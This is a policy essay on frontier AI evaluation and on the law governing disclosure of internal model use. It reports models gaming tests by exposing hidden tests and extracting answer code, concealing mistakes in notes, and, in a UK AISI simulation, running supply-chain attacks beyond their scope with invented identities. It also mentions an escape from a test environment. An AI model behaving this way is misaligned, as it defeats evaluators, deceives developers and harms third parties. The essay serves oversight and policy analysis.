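These results rest on strong assumptions: that developers know how their systems will perform, care only about expected profit, and need a licence to make that profit. But a developer can profit from using a model internally without selling anything. As with the unenforceable cap, a bad licence would keep the model off the market, but the company could still use it in its own research. The paper is most useful as a check on rules for products that developers want to sell, and as a warning that requirements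 that are sound individually may not be enforceable together.

### How scoring can change the verdict

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by its "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it used its interim submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

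Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains the three ways METR could treat these attempts. They produce very different estimates:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

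METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Its test has too few long tasks to measure well in this range. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 16 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method but not under either of the others.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants to know what work the model will do properly. In safety screening, though, it makes a model that cheats more look less capable and therefore less dangerous. Counting cheating as success probably overstates the model's capability, because finding the answer to a long task doesn't show that the model could do weeks of work without it.

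Testers can avoid some of this difficulty by reporting cheating as a separate result. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, counts as cheating any prohibited or out-of-scope action taken to achieve a task's goal. It found that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests at least sometimes, and that Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

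METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. Because its own measurement was so uncertain, METR based this judgment partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. An outside tester's conclusion can therefore depend on the developer's information even when the tester runs its own tests. METR disclosed this reliance and OpenAI's right to review the post, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

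Refusals cause a similar scoring problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as wrong answers and 90% if they counted as right. The threshold, based on experts' answers, was 80%. OpenAI used the higher score to judge whether the model had crossed it, which is sensible because a model that refuses a question may well be able to answer it correctly.

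### How the setting can change the verdict

In December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. Unlike its earlier simulations, this one had no planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

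This separation looks very clear partly because of how long the models had. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If UK AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded at least half the time, but GPT-6 Astra at most half. With a ten-hour limit, most of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have counted as failures too. In separate work, UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes both a model's measured capability and how fast AI appears to be advancing.

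The results could understate or overstate the danger. UK AISI regards them as a minimum because better tools, a larger budget or human help might let the models do more. But the simulated network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

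Test results also depend on which tasks are chosen. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 59% of one set of long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for Sol. On shorter tasks that involved evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. A tester who used only the evasion tasks would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

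### The supply-chain test of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's best-known test of GPT-6 Astra examined what the model would do, as well as what it could do. Before the model's public release, UK AISI gave it a security task in a simulation and recorded whether it attacked targets outside the task's limits. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), in 29.2% of runs Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

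UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the simulation were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A tester could therefore rate Astra better than the older models at checking with its supervisors but much worse at staying within its limits.

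UK AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block this kind of attack. OpenAI explains that UK AISI also did this in another test, to measure the model's underlying capability. The 29.2% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the public product would complete such an attack, and better evidence of what could happen if the classifiers failed or someone removed them. UK AISI said the main limitation of its results was that the model may have been aware it was in a simulation.

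Astra misbehaved more than four times as often as Sol in UK AISI's test, but OpenAI's own tests favour Astra. OpenAI's system card describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of OpenAI's tests, a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

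Both results could be right. Most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, whereas UK AISI used earlier incidents to look for a particular kind of failure. Astra may be better behaved in everyday work and worse in the rare situations where an attack would help it finish a task. OpenAI's figure is more useful for predicting how often staff will run into problems, while UK AISI's is more useful for judging how bad those problems might be. Even the low rate of one serious flag in about 1,600 tasks would add up to roughly 630 in a million tasks.

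For internal deployment, the test without classifiers may be closer to real use, because researchers often work with versions that lack the public product's filters. But OpenAI says it monitors all work in which Astra models use tools, and that its monitoring system alerts staff who can stop the model. UK AISI's published rates don't measure how well those controls work. To find out, an outside tester would need the version that staff use, with its actual permissions, and would have to check whether the alerts arrive in time for staff to act.

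## What does the law require developers to disclose about internal use?

Developers have to tell the public very little about internal use. Three American states have frontier AI laws, but only California's was in force in December 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. California's law requires large developers to publish a general account of how they manage the risks of internal use and to send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments. They don't have to announce that an internal model exists. The European Union's AI Act may require more, but whether it covers a model used only inside the company is unsettled.

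### Four laws compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) became the model for the other states. New York's RAISE Act took its final form in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. Its amendments replaced much of the act's original text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

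Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The audit details here come from the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed. The final penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the starting dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

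The EU column combines the AI Act with its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; internal-use duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models; strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue threshold |
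| What triggers a duty | Being a large developer; assessing internal risk; giving a model to a third party | Same, plus registration before operating a model in the state | Same as New York, plus a yearly audit | Placing a model on the market; whether internal use is enough is disputed |
| What is public | Safety framework; a report on each released model | Same, plus a list of registered developers | Same as New York, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of safety documents where needed to reduce systemic risk |
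| What is confidential | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally quarterly | Same | Same | Full safety framework; detailed reports on marketed models |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Independent compliance audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the European Commission can investigate |
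| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

The state laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A model that falsifies research or manipulates customers would usually fall outside this definition.

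The revenue threshold is poorly suited to private deployment. A company that uses its best model only internally and sells little could earn less than $500 million a year. It would then not have to give the state a framework or summaries, however capable the model was. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the penalties for not reporting them apply only to large developers.

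### How SB 53 treats internal use

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use. A restricted release therefore counts as deployment unless its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If it counts, the developer has to publish a report by the time the release starts. Internal use doesn't count, so Anthropic had no duty to publish such a report during the six weeks when only its staff used Mythos Preview, and it would never have to publish one for Model 2 if the model stayed inside the company.

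A large developer has two main duties concerning internal use. The first is to publish a framework covering ten topics. These include how the developer protects the weights (the numbers that determine what a model does) of unreleased models from theft, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and justify any material change within 30 days. California can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework.

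However, the developer decides what to promise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says that the bill sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. A cautious company that promises a lot therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little.

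The second duty is to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. New York allows a different schedule only if its regulator agrees, which is a small but sensible improvement. Because the duty covers "any assessment", a developer that carries out fewer assessments has less to summarise. A developer would break the law if it skipped regular assessments promised in its framework, but it writes that framework itself.

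SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. This prohibition probably covers the confidential summaries, because it isn't limited to published documents.

### What does "extensively internally" mean?

Under SB 53, the framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define the phrase. It could refer to how many staff use the model, how much computing power it uses, how long staff have used it or how much they depend on it. If 20 engineers try a model for a week and 2,000 are using it a month later, the company can choose when use became extensive.

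The phrase appears only in the item about reviewing assessments. The duty to send summaries and the item about managing internal risk refer simply to "internal use", so Kwon and Casper overstate the phrase's role when they treat it as the threshold at which internal use becomes regulated. A developer could argue about when a review was due, but would have more trouble arguing that a lightly used model was exempt from the summaries.

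Disclosure rules are much weaker for closed government use. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer that must publish a report may still redact information to protect national security.

### How California removed the public duty

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publicly disclose risk assessments of models they use internally. By the hearing on 11 September 2025, legislators had replaced public disclosure with confidential summaries. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", but doesn't identify who asked for the change.

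According to the same list, legislators had dropped the bill's independent audits, which would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The governor had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, the year before, so supporters had reason to accept a weaker one.

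The enacted law's stated reason for keeping assessments of internal use secret is that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of a weak point in a company's monitoring, but it doesn't explain why the public should not learn that an assessment took place or how many models it covered.

### Do the incident rules cover what happened in 2026?

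Most of the known incidents of 2026 probably fell outside the state reporting rules. A critical safety incident under SB 53 is one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

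New York and the Illinois Senate's version use the same definition. Nobody is known to have died or been physically injured in the break-ins at Hugging Face or the Australian Medicare portal, and neither appears to have caused anything near $1 billion in damage, so deception is the only part of the definition that might apply. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment before attacking Hugging Face, so a regulator might argue that they had deceived the company, but it would also have to show an increase in catastrophic risk. The argument is harder to make for the Medicare break-in, since the public account gives no clear sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. The notes that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote to conceal mistakes were deceptive, but their connection to a catastrophe is doubtful.

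Under the first item, a company would not have to report that a foreign government had stolen the weights of its strongest internal model if the government had not yet used the model to hurt anyone. The legislature limited some categories to incidents that caused harm, which defeats much of the purpose of an early warning.

If the Medicare break-in had qualified, California's deadline would have fallen by 27 August and a 72-hour deadline by 15 August, because OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August. Both dates are earlier than 10 September, when OpenAI told Australia. But the company would have reported to an American state office, not to the victim. California's law allows officials to forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments.

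New York's deadline is also harder than California's to postpone by investigating slowly. It starts when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, whereas California's starts when the developer discovers the incident.

The EU's Code is broader in this respect. According to Kwon and Casper, developers must report serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if they never release it. Initial reports are due within five days for such a breach, including theft of the model's weights, and within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

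Other American rules apply only when an incident causes a familiar kind of harm. CNA explained in September 2026 that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors, and that all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may therefore have no clear duty to tell the public.

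### Does the EU AI Act reach purely internal models?

The argument that the AI Act covers internal use begins with its definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system for the provider's own use. A company that gives its staff a system it built seems to fit this definition. Matteo Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives several arguments for this conclusion and tests them against the objections. Kwon and Casper largely follow his reading.

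The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Its scope provision refers to putting systems into service, but for models it refers only to placing them on the market. According to Recital 97, part of the explanatory text that guides interpretation, if a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Internal models usually need tools and connections to company software before they can do real work, so Kwon and Casper think most would qualify.

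The best argument on the other side comes from the same recital, which exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for its developer's next product would have trouble meeting this test, while the version of Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis might meet it easily. Because the exemption depends on a model's connection to products and people's rights, a very dangerous research model could qualify.

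Two other exclusions concern research. The first covers systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that this includes models built to study AI safety but not a model that speeds up commercial development, and theirs is the more natural reading of the phrase. The second covers research and testing before a product reaches the market or enters service, so it shouldn't apply to a system that staff already rely on.

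Where a model is used may matter as much as any of this. A model used only in a San Francisco office is not obviously in service in the EU. The Act can also apply to a foreign provider when people in the EU use its system's output, but it is unclear whether software that an internal model helped write counts as output. The Act seems fairly likely to cover a model that does product engineering in a European office, but it is doubtful that it covers one that does mathematics in California.

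Even if the Act applies, regulators might not learn much about internal models. Kwon and Casper expect them to receive only a high-level safety framework and incident reports, because the Code requires detailed model reports only when a developer places a model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97. If integrating a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the developer should have to file a detailed report as well.

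### Three gaps and a circular problem

Kwon and Casper analysed the position as of January 2026 and found three gaps.

The first problem is unclear scope. Besides the phrase "extensively internally" and the uncertainty over European rules, they point to a mismatch in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. But it would ban non-compliant deployment only outside the developer's custody, so a company could ignore the request and keep using the model internally without breaching that ban.

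Kwon and Casper suggest defining scope by what a system does, such as working on sensitive infrastructure, or by the total computing power used to run it. The computing measure is easier to verify but a cruder guide to danger. The present threshold for training has the same weakness. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Stix and colleagues assumed, after two years a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027.

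Their second gap is that assessments are fixed while the systems keep changing. Quarterly summaries are frequent by regulatory standards, but one could still describe a model the developer has already replaced. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three generations of internal models between July and October 2026. The Code suits internal systems better because it ties reassessment to material changes, including access to more tools or computing power. But the developer decides which changes are material, and each of 50 small changes might seem too minor to mention.

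The last gap is that regulators have less information than developers. The state laws require summaries but not the test results or logs behind them, and California's regulator has no specific power under SB 53 to demand the rest. Whistleblowers could supply some of this information, but SB 53's new protections cover only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

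This lack of information creates what Kwon and Casper call a circular problem. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its authority and then demands information about it. But only the company has the facts that would establish the regulator's authority over an internal system, such as its training compute and actual use. The regulator also can't ask about a system it doesn't know exists. Kwon and Casper suggest that under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a company could run a powerful internal system unlawfully for years without anyone outside finding out.

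Regulators can identify companies more easily than models, because few companies can afford training runs this large. They can find OpenAI, for example, without a register. Legislators could make models easier to identify by letting a regulator demand a list of every model above the threshold, without having to name one first. None of the three states expressly requires such a list.

### Which gaps has later law closed?

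Later laws have narrowed the information gap but left the other two mostly open. The New York law and the Illinois Senate's version both repeat the phrase "extensively internally" without defining it, and both keep the quarterly default for summaries. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirms that the signed Illinois law includes internal-use summaries and 72-hour incident reports.

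New York and Illinois require large developers to register their names, addresses, major owners and contact details. This lets regulators identify the companies, but not their models. New York can go further without new legislation, because its regulator may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Requiring a list of internal models would be a good use of that power.

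EU law comes closer to creating a register of models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The Commission could therefore learn of a model before its release. The same dispute about scope leaves it unclear whether providers must report models they never intend to release.

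Illinois has made the largest change by adding an annual audit, which Latham & Watkins says has no counterpart in California or New York. Under the Senate's version, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises.

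The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. An auditor could discover that a quarterly summary had left out an important internal assessment, but a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The state would see only a redacted report. The audits don't start until 2028, which is a long wait given how much internal use grew in 2026.

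### Other bills and attempts to override the states

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with outside checks on AI. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given developers that passed some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and set standards for their independence. Neither bill focused on internal use, though both could have made later audits easier. Their legislative session ended on 30 November 2026, so a bill that had not become law by then would have to be reintroduced.

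In September 2026 there was no federal law aimed specifically at frontier developers. CNA describes a Senate proposal that would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies were taking precautions against harm. Another federal bill would require developers to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. This requirement would cover the alarming test results that state incident rules mostly miss. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, both proposals will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

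The federal government has also tried to restrain the states. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul signed the original RAISE Act only days later, according to the National Law Review. The order can't overturn a state law by itself, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. New York still finalised its law in March, and Illinois passed one in July.

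California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own, though New York would still require copies of the reports. The Illinois Senate's version would let a federal regime replace the whole Act, but only if it also required independent audits. A weak federal reporting rule would not qualify under any of these provisions, though Congress could still override the state laws.

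### What have the laws produced so far?

Much of what the laws require developers to submit is confidential. California's public records law doesn't apply to the internal-use summaries, so outsiders can't check how many companies have filed them. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports on critical safety incidents from 1 January 2027, with the details anonymised and combined. New York's reports begin in 2028, and those in the Illinois Senate's version begin in 2029. None of these reports has to include the number of internal-use summaries received.

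The public can see frameworks and reports on released models, but SB 53 is only partly responsible for them. According to the law's findings, the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. The law's main contribution was to make breaking those commitments punishable. Some of the most useful disclosures of 2026, including Anthropic's account of Model 2 and OpenAI's six incident reports, went beyond what SB 53 clearly requires developers to make public.

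Enforcement should be easier to observe, because California's attorney general has to bring a civil case to collect a penalty. CNA's September explanation of the law says fines can reach $1 million but doesn't mention any company that had paid one. Outsiders have so few facts that a lack of cases is poor evidence that every company has complied.

### Objections and replies

Industry groups resisted SB 53 partly because of the burden it would impose. Hochul raised a related objection to New York's original bill, which she thought imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She responded by aligning the bill with California's law, which also leaves an important phrase undefined.

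Lawyers disagree about how much trouble the differences between state laws will cause. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws are similar enough to act as a national standard. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from another firm, calls New York's version "another unique state standard" because of differences such as the 72-hour deadline. A company can mostly avoid this trouble by meeting the strictest deadline everywhere. The cost of writing four summaries a year is a weak objection, since the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The cost of audits and secure record-keeping deserves more attention.

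For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million, or 3%. A developer that expected to lose a major contract by disclosing might rationally pay the California penalty instead.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because a regulator's files can leak or reach other agencies. The state laws address this by allowing redactions, limiting access and exempting the summaries from public records requests. New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting error, because it refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. The same law requires a confidential channel, so the legislature's intention is clear, but a developer would reasonably want the reference corrected.

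Kwon and Casper reply that regulators in other industries already handle valuable secrets. Nuclear inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies give regulators detailed trial protocols before testing begins. Confidential oversight is therefore possible, but companies would have little reason to trust an AI regulator until it had secure facilities and expert staff.

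The compelled-speech objection is that the First Amendment limits a state's power to make companies express opinions. Trump's order asked officials to identify state AI laws whose disclosure rules might violate the amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and moderated hate speech and similar content. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, also in 2024, the court took a similar view of a requirement to assess how online services might expose children to harmful material. Those assessments were confidential, so confidentiality alone may not protect SB 53's summary requirement from the same objection.

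Courts give states more freedom to require factual and uncontroversial information about commercial products. Supporters of SB 53 can also point out that developers write their own frameworks and that the law doesn't make them adopt the state's opinion about AI. The objection is much stronger against a duty to judge catastrophic risk, which experts dispute, than against a duty to report that a model exists, when staff started using it and which safeguards were running. Current laws mostly don't require developers to report those facts.

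## What should be disclosed, and what can safely stay secret?

Developers should tell the public which of their strongest models they use internally, what kinds of work those models do, and how much of that work people check. These facts are informative and give little help to attackers or rivals. Details of how safeguards work and where they fail can stay with a regulator or an auditor. It is harder to decide whether to publish computing figures and test scores for dangerous abilities.

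State laws let developers decide most of what goes into an internal-use report. Two groups of researchers have proposed what else it should contain.

### A list of questions for developers

Charnock and colleagues sort the information they want into four categories. The table gives their main questions, with an asterisk beside the four they would put first.

| Category | Questions for the developer |
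|---|---|
| Capabilities | How are internal models related to public ones? How do their abilities differ in relevant fields?* How do they score on tests of coding and AI research? What share of internal inference (the running of trained models) do they account for? |
| Usage | Which tasks do they do? Do they work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?* |
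| Safety mitigations | Which mitigations are in place?* How has the company tried to defeat them? How do the models score on tests of misalignment, and of how easily people can monitor their reasoning? |
| Governance | Which uses does the company prohibit? Who has access? Which worrying behaviours does it monitor, and how does it plan to respond?* How often does it revise its rules? |

Charnock and colleagues chose the four priorities because they offer a large benefit for little burden or risk. Companies already publish some of this information or have promised to. OpenAI, for example, has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. That makes the priorities easy to adopt, but it also means they favour information companies are comfortable revealing. The exception is the share of training changes that a human expert reviews. A low share would embarrass a company, and the share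 directly affects whether a fault in one model could pass unnoticed to the next.

The researchers also considered asking how many internal deployments are active and how long each has run, but gave these questions a lower priority. This looks like a mistake, because outsiders can draw conclusions from a company's silence about a model only if they know it exists. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to compile an inventory of internal models anyway, so publishing a count and some start dates would take very little extra work.

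One proposal calls for a new report whenever a developer's internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. It favors a standalone report over a section in a system card, because system cards appear only when a company releases something and may leave out work unrelated to that release. It doesn't define a significant change, but refers to a possible definition in the other proposal.

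### A standard for risk reports

That proposal comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sets out a single format meant to meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. Developers would provide a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the internal use is acceptably safe.

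The safety case must address two threats: an AI system that does harm on its own initiative, and an insider who misuses, steals or tampers with a model. Either could sabotage AI research, cause a catastrophe directly, or copy the model's weights out of the company. For each threat, the developer considers means, motive and opportunity.

| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acting on its own | Can it write good attack code or hide its reasoning? | Does it misbehave when it appears to be unobserved? | What permissions does it have, and how much bad behaviour do monitors catch? |
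| Insiders | How much more harm could they do with this model than with a public one? | How does the company vet staff, and how many have broken security rules? | Who can copy the weights or use versions without filters? |

Harm requires means, motive and opportunity, so in theory it is enough to show convincingly that a model lacks any one of them. But arguments about means will fail first, because models keep getting more capable. Arguments about opportunity need regular testing by people trying to break the controls, and they become harder to sustain once a model is better at cybersecurity than the people containing it. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour. The researchers therefore ask for evidence on all three.

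Three questions determine when a report is due:

1. Is the system riskier than anything the developer has released? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have come from a training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If not, the standard requires nothing beyond any basic legal duty.
2. Does the system, or a serious incident, undermine the previous safety case? If so, the developer has 14 days to send the regulator an update, which covers everything if the damage is significant and only the changed factors if it is partial.
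3. If the safety case still holds, have three months passed since the last report? If so, a quarterly report is due, though it may largely repeat the previous one.

The depth of a report depends on how much the risk has grown. After a large jump in the model's ability, the developer needs to run new attacks on the safeguards and new experiments on how much the model helps people do dangerous things. After a quarter with little change, the developer can refer to earlier experiments and update its counts of incidents and users.

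If the 14 days had started when Anthropic's staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, a regulator would have received a full report by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. It could be useful to inform some recipients even earlier. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) argues that sharing information before training starts can improve preparedness and risk assessment.

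One weakness of the standard is that a safety case only has to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI and other tools. If a careless rival releases a dangerous model, the standard becomes easier for every company to meet. Charnock and colleagues warn about a similar excuse, in which a company defends poor governance by pointing to a competitor whose governance is worse. A regulator should therefore ask for the total risk as well as the added risk.

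The other weakness is that the developer decides whether its own safety case still holds. Charnock and colleagues would require the developer to report any new privileged use, even if it believes the old safety case covers the risk. This rule is better because a regulator can more easily check whether a model is being used for something new than whether a safety case still holds.

### How can disclosure do harm?

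Disclosure can help attackers, reveal a company's research strategy, provoke rivals and discourage staff from criticising the company's practices.

How much disclosure helps attackers depends on the kind of safety measure. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch violations. A company can publish the principles it trains a model to follow without exposing many weak points, but a description of what its monitors look for could show an attacker what to avoid. The attacker might also be the company's own model, so Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers consider what a misbehaving AI could learn from a report. They would put information on insiders in a confidential annex, because the rules for vetting staff and granting access would help anyone trying to get around them.

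Hiding safeguards from everyone would be worse, though. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. He could not have done this from a public summary, so sensitive details should go to people who can test the safeguards.

How much a report harms a company's research strategy depends on how specific it is. Competitors will already have guessed "We use AI for coding and training data." If the company explains at which point in training it uses a model, and for what, it may reveal months of work.

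Publicity can also make staff less candid. Delaney and colleagues want each report to present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusions, and to include odd behaviour by a model even when it falls far short of a catastrophe. A safety team will find this easier if it isn't writing for journalists. Charnock and colleagues think confidential reviews may also make companies more open with reviewers. However, the public version could become an advertisement. To prevent this, regulators should require both versions to reach the same overall conclusion about risk, even if only the confidential one contains the full dissent.

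### Can more information make a race more dangerous?

The best-known argument that it can is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, *n* teams race to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

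A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can draw level by choosing *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore holds back only if:

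*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

With maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader sets its safety level at only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. A close race is very dangerous when everyone can see how close it is. If teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams take more risks than strong ones, and a weak team wins only when all its rivals are weak too.

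The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to calculate the chance of disaster with two teams.

| Importance of skill (μ) and enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
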